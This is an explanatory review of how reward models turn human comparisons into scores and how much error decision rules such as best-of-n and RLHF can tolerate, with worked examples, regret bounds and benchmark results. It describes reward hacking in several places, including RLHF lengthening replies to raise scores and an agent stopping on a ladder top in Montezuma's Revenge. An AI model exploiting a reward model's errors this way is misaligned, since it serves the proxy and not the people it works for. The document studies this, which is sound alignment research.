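# Using learned reward models as predicted utilities: how much error decision rules can tolerate

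## Reward models, predicted utilities and decision rules

A reward model is a learned function that predicts how much a person or group would value an outcome. Most reward models today score the replies of AI language models. Developers collect human judgements about pairs of replies and use them to fit a function that can score any reply. They then use the scores in place of further human judgements, which are slow and expensive to collect. Using the scores as the training signal for a language model is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers can also use the scores to choose one of several replies or to flag cases that a person should review.

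Each of these uses needs a decision rule, a procedure that chooses an option based on predicted values. Predictions contain errors, and decision rules differ a good deal in how much error they tolerate. Some perform very well when predictions are accurate but terribly when they are bad. More cautious rules give up some of the benefit of accurate predictions to limit the harm from bad ones.

Suppose a user asks an assistant how to get red wine out of a wool jumper, and the assistant has three candidate replies. The brief reply gives the right method in two sentences. The stepwise reply gives the same method at more length, with one needless step. The padded reply runs to a page and recommends hot water, which shrinks wool. A reply's true utility, written u, is how good it really is for the person concerned. Let the true utilities of the three replies be 2.0, 1.5 and 0.5. We can state these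 numbers only because the example is invented; in practice, nobody observes true utility in full. A reward model estimates u for each reply, and this estimate is the reply's predicted utility, written û. The simplest decision rule, the plug-in rule, picks the reply with the highest predicted utility, as if the predictions were true.

### From comparisons to scores

One person's 7 out of 10 is another person's 5, so developers usually ask which of two replies is better. Lambert, in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture on how laboratories gather such judgements, reports that almost everyone trains on pairwise choices and keeps numerical ratings on the side. To turn the choices into scores, developers use the Bradley–Terry model. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, trace it to work by Zermelo in 1929 and by Bradley and Terry in 1952;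 sports analysts have long used it to rank players from the results of their games. It gives the probability that a person prefers reply x to reply y as

P(x over y) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(x) − r(y))))

where r is the score. Equal scores give a probability of one half, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%.

Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, derive this formula by assuming that every reply has a fixed utility. An annotator (a person who compares replies) adds a private error to each of the two utilities and picks the reply with the larger sum, so x wins whenever u(x) − u(y) exceeds y's error minus x's. If that difference in errors follows a logistic distribution, the chance that it falls below any number t is 1/(1 + exp(−t)), and substituting u(x) − u(y) for t gives the formula. Many authors also multiply the gap in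 utilities by a sharpness s. At s = 0 people choose either reply with equal probability, and at very large s they nearly always choose the better one. Researchers usually set s to 1 because choices alone are not enough to separate s from the scale of u.

Suppose 100 people compare each pair of replies about the jumper. The brief reply beats the stepwise one 62 times and the padded one 82 times, and the stepwise reply beats the padded one 73 times. Fitting by maximum likelihood means choosing the scores that make these results most probable. For a single pair, the best-fitting gap between scores is the logarithm of the odds, so the first comparison alone would put the brief reply ln(62/38) ≈ 0.49 ahead. With three pairs, the gaps must be consistent with one another, and the best fit makes each reply's expected number of wins equal its actual number, which is 144 for the brief reply, 111 for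 the stepwise one and 45 for the padded one. If we set the padded reply's score to 0, the brief reply scores very nearly 1.5 and the stepwise one very nearly 1.0.

The gaps between the scores match the gaps between the true utilities, but the overall level of the scores doesn't, and more data would not help because the formula contains only the difference between two scores. Adding 10 to all three scores leaves every probability unchanged. As Fang and colleagues explain, statisticians fix the level by convention, either by making the scores sum to zero or by setting one of them to zero, as above. They also note that one such convention is enough only if a chain of comparisons connects all the items. Replies to different questions are normally never compared, so the data leave a separate constant undetermined for each question. A score of 1.5 on a laundry answer and 0.9 on a tax answer therefore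 doesn't show that the first user got the better service. This doesn't affect the plug-in rule, because picking the best of three replies requires only the right order, as Sun and colleagues stress. The missing constant matters when a rule compares a score with a fixed threshold, for instance "send the reply if it scores above 1, otherwise ask a person".

Real reward models are trained on far fewer than 100 comparisons per pair. Sun and colleagues contrast them with a public leaderboard of chatbots, where 130 models had taken part in more than 26,000 comparisons each. In reward modelling, a given reply typically appears in one comparison, so N replies come with N/2 comparisons. These are too few to estimate a separate score for each reply, so developers train a neural network that computes a score from the text, adjusting it so that the formula gives high probability to the choices people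 made. The network scores a new reply by extrapolating from other replies with similar features. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) applied this idea to pairs of short video clips of an agent's behaviour, using predicted reward in place of chess's Elo points. It also assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random, which keeps every predicted probability between 5% and 95%.

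The formula can also be wrong about people. If one reply wins every comparison, the likelihood keeps rising as its score rises, and no finite fit exists unless the developer adds a penalty on large scores. If people prefer x to y, y to z and z to x, no set of scores can reproduce their choices. A less obvious failure can occur without a cycle. In an example from *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026), people prefer x to y and x to z by the same small margin, and y to z by five times that margin, measured in log-odds. The best Bradley–Terry fit puts z at 0, x at about 8/3 of the small margin and y at about 10/3. The plug-in rule therefore picks y because of its large win over z, although x beats both of its rivals head to head.

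### The prediction, the rule and the true utility

We can easily confuse the prediction û, the rule that uses it, and the true utility u by which we judge the choice. In *Algorithms with Predictions*, a survey of algorithms that use machine-learned predictions, Mitzenmacher and Vassilvitskii (2020) deliberately separate the predictor from the algorithm. They treat the predictor as a black box with a given amount of error and prove how well the algorithm performs at that error, so the result holds whether the prediction comes from a neural network, a decision tree or a guess.

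A more accurate reward model does not necessarily lead to better choices, since the extra accuracy may concern replies that the decision rule would never have picked. Lambert makes a related complaint about benchmark accuracy for reward models, which he calls a proxy for a proxy. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) warned that if the same pool of labellers supplies the training data and the final evaluation, a high score shows that the model fits their judgements, but not whether those judgements capture what we care about.

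### Random and systematic error

Annotators are noisy. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days, without seeing their earlier answers, and chose the same side 68% of the time. Suppose each person has a usual answer and gives it with probability p, independently on each occasion. The probability of agreement is then p² + (1 − p)², which equals 0.68 when p = 0.8. Under this assumption, one answer in five differs from the person's usual answer, but these independent errors largely average out over many answers. The typical error in the measured share is 4 percentage points with 100 answers and 0.4 with 10,000.

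Random noise shrinks the fitted gaps. If coin flips replace a quarter of the labels, a true preference of 82% appears as 74%, and the fitted gap falls from 1.5 to about 1.0. But the order stays the same, and the plug-in rule uses only the order. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) tested something similar by corrupting training labels at random. With a quarter of the labels corrupted, average accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of whether a reward model ranks the better reply higher, fell only from 0.843 to 0.804.

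Systematic error has a pattern, and more data of the same kind does not remove it. The standard case is length. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) collects evidence from several data-gathering pipelines that annotators tend to choose the longer reply. A simple way to describe this, which *BA-DPO* (2026) uses for annotator bias in general, is a bonus added to the utility of any reply that has the favoured attribute. Give the three replies such a bonus:

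| Reply | True utility u | Length bonus | Score û with unlimited data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brief | 2.0 | 0.0 | 2.0 |
| Stepwise | 1.5 | 0.8 | 2.3 |
| Padded | 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 |

The free constant is set so that the brief reply's score equals its utility. These annotators choose the padded reply over the brief one 62% of the time. Adding ten thousand more annotators like them would only estimate the wrong gap more precisely, and the plug-in rule would still recommend hot water.

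The two cases differ in whether the errors centre on the truth. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) applies this distinction to fatigue and distress among annotators. If these states vary independently and their effects centre on a stable preference, they add noise that averaging reduces. If working conditions push judgements persistently in one direction, the shift survives averaging, even when the annotators' states are independent of one another. The paper offers this as a hypothesis to test and does not measure the effect. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reports a measured case in which inconsistency that could look like random noise in individuals had a direction in the aggregate. In a dataset of harm ratings on a 100-point scale, the less consistent half of the annotators gave ratings about 13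 points lower than the more consistent half.

A reward model can also make errors that its annotators did not make. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) rewrote replies to add one feature at a time, such as length, list formatting or jargon, and compared the choices of reward models and language-model judges with those of people. The models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases. On these pairs, the added features correlated negatively with human choices (−0.12 on average) and positively with the choices of a reward model (+0.36).

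Subtracting a known bias from a reward model's scores can fail because the direction of the bias varies between models. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) gave five reward models right and wrong answers to school mathematics problems, in concise and wordy versions. Length affected the accuracy of all five. An older model favoured wordy answers, while several newer ones, whose developers had curated the training data to remove that preference, gave right answers lower scores for being long. Subtracting points for length would have made those newer models worse.

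### Regret, ratios and what a guarantee assumes

We can compare rules by their regret, which is the true utility of the best available option minus that of the option chosen. In the jumper example, the plug-in rule has regret 0 with the accurate scores and 2.0 − 0.5 = 1.5 with the length-biased ones. A ratio guarantee instead bounds the best utility divided by the utility obtained, which is 2.0/0.5 = 4 with the length-biased scores. Adding a constant to every utility leaves regret unchanged but changes the ratio. Adding 10, for example, lowers the ratio to 12/10.5, or about 1.14, for the same choice. Bradley–Terry scores have no natural zero, so a ratio guarantee requires fixing one first, for example by having utilities run from 0 to 1.

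A rule's consistency is its worst-case performance when the predictions are correct, and its robustness is its worst-case performance when they may be arbitrarily wrong. Mitzenmacher and Vassilvitskii illustrate both terms with a skier who can rent skis for 1 dollar a day or buy them for, say, 10 dollars, and who has only a forecast of how many days she will ski. The plug-in rule buys at once if the forecast exceeds 10 days and otherwise rents throughout. Its cost exceeds the optimum by at most 1 dollar for each day of forecast error. If she buys and then skis only d days, fewer than 10, she overspends by 10 − d dollars, and the forecast, being above 10, was off by more than 10 − d days. If she rents for d days, more than 10, she overspends by d − 10 dollars, and the forecast, being at most 10, was off by at least d − 10 days.

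The plug-in rule is optimal when the forecast is perfect, so its consistency is 1. But it has no finite robustness. If the forecast is 5 days and she skis for 500, she pays 500 dollars in rent, when buying skis at the start would have cost 10. If she instead ignores the forecast, rents for ten days and buys on the eleventh, she never pays more than twice the optimum, but she can pay that much even when the forecast is right.

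The same tension appears with the three replies. Picking one at random has an expected regret of 0.67 whatever the scores are, while the plug-in rule's regret ranges from 0 to 1.5. No rule that uses only the scores can get the 0 without risking the 1.5, because the biased scores in the table could also occur in a world where the padded reply really was the best of the three. Such a rule has to act the same way in both worlds, so if it is sure to have no regret in one, it has the largest possible regret in the other. Any guarantee better than the one available from ignoring the predictions must therefore rest on an assumption that rules out the world where the scores are biased, or limits how bad that world can be. The assumption may cap the largest error, or the average error over some set of replies, or it may concern calibration, the property that cases with the same prediction have that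 value on average. All of these are empirical claims about a particular reward model, and proving the guarantee does not establish them.

### Whether preferences are the right target

The discussion so far assumes that there is a true utility against which to measure the scores' error. Some critics doubt this. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that people construct preferences from reasons and values, that some values may not be comparable on one scale, and that a single number loses what mattered about them. They also cite a result by Armstrong and Mindermann on the difficulty of learning a person's biases and preferences together from behaviour. In the Bradley–Terry formula, for example, reversing the sign of every utility and of the sharpness s leaves each choice probability unchanged. A person who reliably picks what is good for her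 therefore produces the same data as a person with opposite utilities who reliably picks what is bad for her, and only an assumption about how people err can distinguish them.

Some annotations may also record no preference at all. Ghafouri and colleagues found an annotator who rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. They examined 44 cases in which a person gave clearly different ratings to identical content, and classed 57% as answers with no underlying opinion. They had selected these cases for inconsistency, so the figure is weak evidence about annotation in general, and they accept that many judgements of clear differences in quality probably rest on stable preferences. The problem is most serious for contested questions of value.

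If the critics are right that no single scale exists, regret is undefined and the guarantees do not apply. Otherwise, the mathematics works for any utility taken as true, whether that is the annotators' taste, the user's considered judgement or the user's welfare. The choice changes the size of the error, and therefore how useful a guarantee is. The padded reply has a regret of 0 if the standard is the annotators' taste, including their liking for long replies, and 1.5 if the standard is what happens to the jumper.

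## How prediction error is measured and what each measure guarantees

Once we have chosen which utility counts as true, we can measure how far the predictions are from it. The largest error over all options gives the strongest guarantee, but nobody can measure it for a real reward model. The average squared error over a baseline policy's replies is easier to estimate but guarantees less. Developers mostly publish the share of pairs of replies that a reward model ranks correctly, which guarantees almost nothing about the reply the model ranks highest.

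### Worst-case error

Suppose every prediction is within ε of the truth, so that û(x) lies between u(x) − ε and u(x) + ε for every option x. Then the plug-in rule has a regret of at most 2ε. Let b be the best option and c the one the rule chooses. Because the rule chose c, û(b) is at most û(c), and so

u(b) ≤ û(b) + ε ≤ û(c) + ε ≤ u(c) + 2ε.

One ε comes from underrating the best option and the other from overrating the chosen one, and both can happen at once. The brief reply about the jumper is worth 2.0 and the stepwise one 1.5. With ε = 0.25, a reward model may score both at 1.75, and if the rule breaks the tie in favour of the stepwise reply, it loses 0.5, which is 2ε. No fixed rule for breaking ties can prevent this, because the scores would be equally possible if the stepwise reply were better by 0.5. Tossing a coin halves the expected loss when there are two options. But if n options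 tie and one is better than the rest by 2ε, a random pick loses 2ε(n − 1)/n on average, which quickly approaches 2ε as n grows.

By the same reasoning, if û(x) exceeds û(y) by more than 2ε, then x is certainly better than y. With ε = 0.25, a predicted lead of 0.6 means a true lead of at least 0.1, but with a predicted lead of 0.4, the true gap could be anywhere from −0.1 to 0.9.

An error common to all options is harmless. Write e(x) = û(x) − u(x) for the error on option x. The regret u(b) − u(c) equals û(b) − û(c) + e(c) − e(b), and since û(b) − û(c) is never positive, the regret is at most e(c) − e(b). The arbitrary constant in Bradley–Terry scores therefore cancels out, and we should remove any common shift before measuring ε. The best shift leaves an ε equal to half the distance between the highest and lowest errors. For the length-biased scores, the errors are 0, 0.8 and 2.0, so ε is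 1 after the shift. The bound is then 2.0, and the actual regret is 1.5. (Research on voting usually bounds the ratio of û to u instead, and a common shift does matter there.)

Knowing ε is difficult because a language model can write an endless variety of replies, and no finite test can rule out a large error on an untested one. Even if we could observe true utilities and found errors below ε on all of 1,000 randomly drawn replies, we could conclude only, with 95% confidence, that fewer than about 3 in 1,000 replies drawn the same way have errors above ε. A decision rule that selects replies with high predicted scores may well select replies with these larger errors.

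### Average error and coverage

Theorists therefore often assume a limit on the average error. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) uses the mean squared error over the baseline policy's replies to a given question. We write this as ε², so ε is now a typical error rather than the largest one. A decision rule turns the baseline policy into a new policy that produces some replies more often, and we need to know how large the error is on those replies.

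Let p(x) be the baseline's probability of writing reply x, and q(x) the new policy's. Coverage is the baseline average of the squared ratio between them:

C = Σ p(x) · (q(x)/p(x))².

If the two policies are the same, C is 1. If the new policy always gives one reply that the baseline writes 1% of the time, C is 0.01 × 100² = 100. To bound the new policy's average error, we rewrite it as an average over the baseline and apply the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, by which the average of a product is at most the product of the two root-mean-squares:

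Σ q|e| = Σ p · (q/p) · |e| ≤ √(Σ p(q/p)²) · √(Σ p e²) = √(C·ε²).

The bound can hold with equality. Suppose a reward model scores the brief and stepwise replies correctly but overrates the padded one by 2.0, and the baseline writes the padded reply once in 100 times. The mean squared error is 0.01 × 4 = 0.04, so the typical error, its square root, is 0.2. But the padded reply has the highest score, 2.5, so the plug-in rule always chooses it. C is therefore 100, and the bound is √(100 × 0.04) = 2.0, which equals the average error on the replies the user receives.

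To bound regret, we apply this inequality twice, once to the good policy we want to match and once to the policy the rule produces. The good policy's coverage depends on how often the baseline writes good replies. The rule determines the coverage of the policy it produces, and the plug-in rule does nothing to keep that coverage small.

No rule can avoid the first of these terms. Suppose the baseline writes each of two replies, A and B, 1% of the time, and the reward model scores both at 3. One is actually worth 4 and the other 2, while every other reply is worth at most 3 and is scored correctly. The mean squared error is 0.02. A rule that uses only the scores must behave the same way whichever of A and B is better, so in at least one of the two cases it loses 1 or more on average. The policy that always gives the better reply has a coverage of 100, so the square root of coverage times mean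 squared error is √(100 × 0.02), or about 1.4. Huang and colleagues prove a general lower bound that holds for any baseline policy, any algorithm and any C from 16 up to the largest possible value. In each case, there is a true utility and a reward model with mean squared error ε² for which the algorithm's regret against a policy with coverage at most C is at least ¼√(C·ε²), however much computation the algorithm uses. They also note that mean squared error may not be the tightest measure of a reward model's error, so their bounds may be pessimistic in particular cases.

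As with the worst-case error, we should first subtract the average error for each question, which leaves the variance of the errors. By the same derivation, moving from the baseline to the new policy changes the average error by at most √((C − 1) × variance). This change is small when the new policy is close to the baseline, so its scores are about as trustworthy as the baseline scores on which we measured the error. Calibration is a separate property. A model that gives every reply the average utility is calibrated, but it has a large squared error and is useless for choosing between replies.

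### Ranking accuracy

Ranking accuracy is the share of pairs in which the better reply gets the higher score. Suppose a reward model scores 100 replies, which form 4,950 pairs, and orders 99 of them perfectly but puts the worst one on top. It misorders only the 99 pairs that include the worst reply, so its accuracy is 98%, but the plug-in rule makes the worst possible choice. A model that puts the best reply on top and reverses the order of the other 99 has an accuracy of 2%, yet the plug-in rule has no regret.

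Extremely high accuracy does limit how many replies can be better than the chosen one. Each better reply forms a wrongly ranked pair with the chosen one, so the number of better replies can't exceed the number of wrong pairs. To guarantee a choice among the top ten of 100 replies, we need at most nine wrong pairs, which means an accuracy of 99.8%. Even this doesn't limit the regret, because the tenth-best reply could be far worse than the best.

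Benchmarks for reward models nevertheless mostly measure accuracy. The first RewardBench used pairs of replies, and AIMS's *RewardBench*, a Stanford laboratory's catalogue entry covering 2,733 of its items, classes it as saturated. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) uses sets of four replies, normally one right and three wrong, so random guessing gets 25%. Its 1,865 prompts cover factuality, precise instructions, mathematics, safety and staying on topic, plus questions with several equally good answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. On these last questions, a model also earns credit if the gap between right and wrong answers exceeds the gaps among the right ones. Reward models scored about 20 points lower than on the first version, and the best score at launch was 77.2%.

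Sets of four are closer to what the plug-in rule does, but some researchers turn them back into pairs. *RM-OPD* (2026), for example, counts each set as three comparisons. A model that always ranks the right reply second would score 67% under this count and 0% under the original one, so we can't compare the two kinds of score.

Other benchmarks test for particular weaknesses. JudgeBench has hard questions with objectively correct answers, and Preference Proxy Evaluations includes human preferences between replies that language models wrote. Disagreement among people limits how accurately a reward model can predict their choices. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) cites agreement of only about 63% among the annotators of one widely used dataset.

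RM-Bench varies style separately from substance. In its hard cases, the worse answer has the more elaborate style. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) includes results for a 27-billion-parameter model that scores 88.9% on the easy cases and 42.1% on the hard ones, which is worse than guessing. Its average of 67.6% hides a systematic error in favor of elaborate style. The paper's own debiasing method raised a similar model's hard score from 42.4% to 52.6% but lowered its easy score from 87.6% to 82.0%. The average rose by less than two points, so a developer who looked only at averages would hardly have noticed the improvement on hard cases.

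### Current scores

Several of the best systems now use a general language model as a judge. *Open Rubric System* (2026) presents OpenRS, in which a judge writes criteria for each pair of replies and then compares the pair on each criterion. *Skill-RM* (2026) describes a judge that looks up criteria, reference answers and checking tools as it needs them. Skywork-Reward-V2 is a conventional reward model, trained on pairs to output a single score. Their accuracies, in per cent, are as follows, with GPT-4o as an older judge for comparison:

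| System | RewardBench 2 | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRS, judge with 235 billion parameters | 90.7 | 93.0 | 91.6 |
| OpenRS, judge with 120 billion parameters | 85.7 | 91.7 | 93.3 |
| Skill-RM, judge with 27 billion parameters | 85.0 | 91.5 | 82.1 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8 billion parameters | 84.1 | 92.8 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4o as a judge | 64.9 | 73.1 | 59.8 |

The 90.7% is the developers' own figure, and it depends heavily on the judge. With an 8-billion-parameter judge, OpenRS scores 75.1% on RewardBench 2. When Skill-RM's developers ran OpenRS with the same 27-billion-parameter judge as their own system, OpenRS scored 84.0%.

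Some scores may also reflect familiarity with the test rather than new ability. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) reports that the developers of an earlier Skywork model removed 4,957 training pairs because they overlapped with RewardBench prompts. *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead* questions Skywork-Reward-V2 because its developers reported very large gains on seven benchmarks at once but kept the training data private. Those are reasons for caution, not evidence of contamination.

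### Whether benchmark scores predict results

A developer mainly wants to know whether a higher benchmark score leads to better replies after optimization. In the first of two tests of this, Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each choose the best of 16 candidate replies on tasks including mathematics, coding and factual questions. The average quality of a model's chosen replies correlated strongly with its RewardBench 2 score (0.87).

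They then used 17 reward models to train a language model with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common RLHF algorithm. Very weak reward models gave weak results, but those scoring anywhere from 49.8% to 68.5% gave about equally good ones. Some of the highest-scoring reward models hardly helped because they were derived from a different language model than the one being trained. Results were also worse when the reward model had been trained on different prompts from those used in PPO. The paper concludes that good benchmark accuracy is necessary but not sufficient for RLHF.

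Coverage may explain part of this difference. Keeping one of 16 draws can make a reply at most 16 times as likely as before, so C is at most 16. Training can move the language model further, towards replies unlike those in the benchmark. But the two experiments also differed in the number of reward models and in many other ways, so they don't isolate the effect of coverage.

Other studies found weaker links. *Skill-RM* scored 3.9 points higher than its plainly prompted judge on RewardBench 2, but when each picked from ten answers to school mathematics problems, their accuracies were 97.8% and 97.7%. The judge's accuracy left little room for improvement there, and the gains were clearer on coding and instruction following. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) compared reward models' rankings on three benchmarks for personal preferences with their rankings after optimization. Its own benchmark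 had the highest rank correlations, 0.26 for choosing among candidates and 0.37 for PPO, while those for the other two were between 0.03 and 0.14.

In *R-Align* (2026), accuracy on a set of human preferences had a correlation of 0.37 with performance after RLHF. The correlation rose to 0.95 for a score that also required sound reasoning behind each verdict. But the accuracies all lay between 73% and 76%, and a range that narrow makes a correlation hard to detect. In *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), RLHF with a 7-billion-parameter reward model tended to raise the scores by making replies longer, whereas reply lengths stayed much more stable with a 72-billion-parameter model. The paper concludes that such weaknesses matter more to RLHF than the RewardBench score does. A broad benchmark is therefore a useful guide for choosing among a modest number of candidates, but for training it serves mainly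 to exclude bad reward models.

### Errors over many steps

The decisions so far have each been a single choice, but an agent that books a trip or repairs a program takes many actions in a row. It may compare whole plans using a world model, which is a learned predictor of what each action leads to. *Dual-Frontier* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows that the error in a plan's predicted total is at most the sum of the errors at its steps. If two plans each have 20 steps, with an error of up to 0.05 per step, each predicted total can be wrong by up to 1.0. By the 2ε argument, the plan with the higher prediction can then be worse than the other by up to 2.0.

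Errors about what happens next grow faster than errors about reward. Suppose that a plan has H steps, that each step earns between 0 and 1, that predicted rewards are off by at most a, and that the predicted chances of reaching any set of next states are off by at most d. The reward errors add up to at most H·a. A wrong transition, however, can spoil every later step, so the first can cost up to H − 1, the second up to H − 2, and so on. The total error is therefore at most

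H·a + d·H(H − 1)/2.

With a = d = 0.01, this is 0.55 for a plan of 10 steps, which can earn at most 10. For a plan of 100 steps, it is 50.5. The plug-in rule can lose up to twice that, or 101, but the plan can earn at most 100, so the bound guarantees nothing.

A much smaller error can still reverse the ranking of two plans. Suppose plan A is worth 10.00 and plan B 10.05, each over 20 steps. If the model values B correctly but overestimates every step of A by 0.003, it values A at 10.06 and the plug-in rule chooses A. If errors of this size were independent and centred on zero, they would typically add up to only 0.013 and would seldom reverse the order. Choosing A loses only 0.05 in value, because the plans were nearly equal. Zhu and colleagues also give the opposite case, in which a model predicts entirely wrong states but values every plan correctly because the states it confuses lead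 to equal rewards. The accuracy of a model's state predictions therefore doesn't settle whether a particular choice is safe.

Their agent therefore departs from a reference plan only if the new plan's predicted advantage exceeds a bound on the combined errors of the two predictions, which is the 2ε test applied to sequences. They tried this on three benchmarks that require a language model to call software tools. A small Llama model completed 63% of the tasks alone, 51% when it always followed its world model, and 92% when it used the test. The paper is still under review.

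Watching an agent fail is not enough to set such a bound. Zhu and colleagues prove that any number of recorded episodes can leave it unclear whether the decision rule or the world model caused the failures. The missing information may concern actions the agent never tried.

### Confusing reward with long-run value

One systematic error, treating value as reward, arises only in sequences of states. A state's reward is what it is worth now, while its value also includes everything it is expected to lead to. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) give an example in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*. An assistant sees Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy vegetables, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. In the second case, the assistant should look for healthier ice cream, but a reward model that assigns reward to the vegetables themselves will lead it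 to serve more of them.

The paper uses a three-state example to show how much damage this can do. The common state has a reward of 0, and an agent that tries to leave it rarely succeeds. When it does, it reaches a stepping stone with a reward of −1, where it can stay or go on to the goal. The goal has a large reward, M, and the agent then returns to the common state. Suppose each attempt to leave the common state has a 1% chance of success, and M is 200. A full round then takes 102 steps on average and earns 199, or about 1.95 per step. The worst possible behaviour is to stay on the stepping stone for ever, which earns −1 per step.

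Suppose a reward model gives the correct rewards for the goal and the common state but gives the stepping stone a reward of 2, because people are pleased to see the agent there. Staying on the stepping stone has a predicted reward of 2 per step, while a full round has a predicted reward of 202 over 102 steps, or about 1.98 per step. The plug-in rule therefore stays on the stepping stone, where its true reward is −1 per step.

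An error of 3 is large here, even though the goal gives a reward of 200, because the goal is so hard to reach that no behaviour earns more than 1.95 per step. The loss of 2.95 is just under the worst-case bound of 3. The average error is even easier to overlook. An agent that makes full rounds is on the stepping stone in one step out of 102, so the mean squared error over its steps is 9/102, or about 0.09. Staying on the stepping stone has a coverage of 102, so the bound based on average error is √(102 × 9/102), which is also 3.

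Marklund and colleagues describe the confusion as a weighted average of reward and value. With the numbers above, a weight of about 1.5% on value is enough to make staying look best. They prove that for any weight on value, however small, the plug-in rule chooses the worst possible behaviour if M is large enough and the chance of leaving the common state is small enough.

Ordinary comparison data can cause this confusion between reward and value. Suppose people compare two short clips of an agent that start in the same state and end in different ones. If they prefer the clip with better prospects, their choices depend on the difference in value between the end states. The standard fitting method assumes that only the rewards in the clips matter, so it assigns the end states rewards that differ by that amount. With unlimited data of this kind and enough comparisons to connect all the states,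 the learned reward equals the value function plus a constant. With longer clips, the learned reward is a mixture of the true reward and the value function.

The theorem about small weights covers only this example, and Marklund and colleagues say that their definition of the confusion is probably too strict for real settings. They expect trouble wherever the most rewarding states are hard to revisit and some promising but unrewarding state is easy to stay in. Van Roy's lecture notes *Reward Learning* (2025) give an example from the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The player has to climb a ladder to reach a key, and an agent trained on human comparisons climbed to the top and stopped there.

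The remedy in his notes is to change the model of how people choose. Each clip's score becomes the sum of the rewards it shows and the estimated value of its last state. The developer fits a reward function and a value function to the same choices, and the agent can then pursue the reward function alone. Marklund and colleagues warn that separating the two perfectly may be too difficult. In their example, the agent stays on the stepping stone even if only a small amount of value remains in the learned reward.

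## Picking the highest prediction: selection bias and extreme errors

The plug-in rule tends to pick an option whose predicted utility is too high, even when every prediction is unbiased, meaning that errors above and below the true utility balance out on average. An option usually gets the highest prediction partly because it is good and partly because its error happens to be favourable. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. Others call it the winner's curse or postdecision surprise, and *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) describes it as an instance of regression to the mean.

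The proof takes one line. Let b be the best option and c the one the rule chooses, which varies with the errors. Since û(c) is always at least û(b), the same holds for their averages:

average û(c) ≥ average û(b) = u(b) ≥ average u(c).

The average difference between û(c) and u(c) is the expected disappointment. With three equally good options and independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 1, it is 0.85. It shrinks as the true utilities move apart, because errors then change the choice less often. If the true utilities are 1 apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54 and the rule picks the best option 73% of the time. If they are 2 apart, the figures are 0.21 and 92%. The values 0.54 and 0.21 come from Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction. The original article reported 0.22 and 0.05 because of a simulation error.

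### A hundred options

Suppose now that there are 100 options, and that their true utilities and prediction errors are all independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each prediction is the sum of a utility and an error, so predictions have a standard deviation of √2. The largest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution is 2.51 on average, so the highest prediction averages √2 × 2.51 ≈ 3.55. Utility and error contribute equally to the spread of the predictions, so on average half of any prediction is utility and half is error. The option with the highest prediction therefore has an average true utility of about 1.77, compared with 2.51 for the option chosen with perfect information.

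*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives the general formula for the disappointment, (1 − h) × σ × m, where h is the share of the predictions' variance that comes from true utility, σ is the predictions' standard deviation, and m is the expected maximum of as many standard normal draws as there are predictions. Here h is one half, so the disappointment is 0.5 × 1.41 × 2.51 ≈ 1.77.

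Despite the disappointment of 1.77, no other way of using these predictions would do better than picking the highest. That pick is worth 1.77 on average, while a random pick would be worth 0. The overstatement causes harm when we compare the winning prediction with an option whose value we know more accurately. If we could instead have an option known to be worth 2.0, the plug-in rule would nearly always reject it for one predicted to be worth about 3.55, and would lose 0.23 on average.

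A threshold can have the same effect even when there is only one candidate. In an example from the same paper, a developer adopts a change to a language model only if its measured effect is positive. Suppose the change makes the model worse by 1 and the measurement error has a standard deviation of 1. The measured effect will be positive 16% of the time. In those cases the error averages 1.53, so the harmful change looks like an improvement of about 0.53 on average.

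### Shrinking the predictions

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each prediction with a prior, which is what we believed about the options before seeing the predictions. If utilities and errors are normal and the prior mean is m, the best estimate of an option's utility is

m + h(û − m), where h = variance of u / (variance of u + variance of the error).

For the 100 options, m is 0 and h is one half, so the winning prediction of 3.55 shrinks to 1.77. The expected disappointment is then zero, because the shrunk prediction equals the average true utility of all options with the same original prediction. The rule uses only the predictions, so once we know them, learning which option it picked gives us no more information about that option's error.

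Shrinking every prediction by the same factor towards the same mean leaves their order unchanged, so the plug-in rule makes the same choice as before. The choice can change if some predictions are noisier than others. Suppose 50 of the 100 options have errors with a standard deviation of 0.5 and the other 50 have errors with a standard deviation of 2. The values of h are then 0.8 and 0.2:

| Group of 50 options | Average highest prediction | After shrinking (equals average true utility) |
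|---|---|---|
| Error of 0.5 | 2.51 | 2.01 |
| Error of 2 | 5.03 | 1.01 |

The plug-in rule almost always picks from the noisy group and gets about 1.0. With shrunk predictions, the same rule gets slightly more than 2.0. A reward model's predictions may well be noisier for some candidates than for others, since its training data contains many replies similar to some candidates and few similar to others.

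There is some evidence that shrinkage works outside textbook examples. In *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, Mudd and colleagues (2026) report that their shrinkage method reduced bias more than existing methods in simulations and in evaluations at Meta, even when the data departed substantially from the method's assumptions.

### When shrinkage fails

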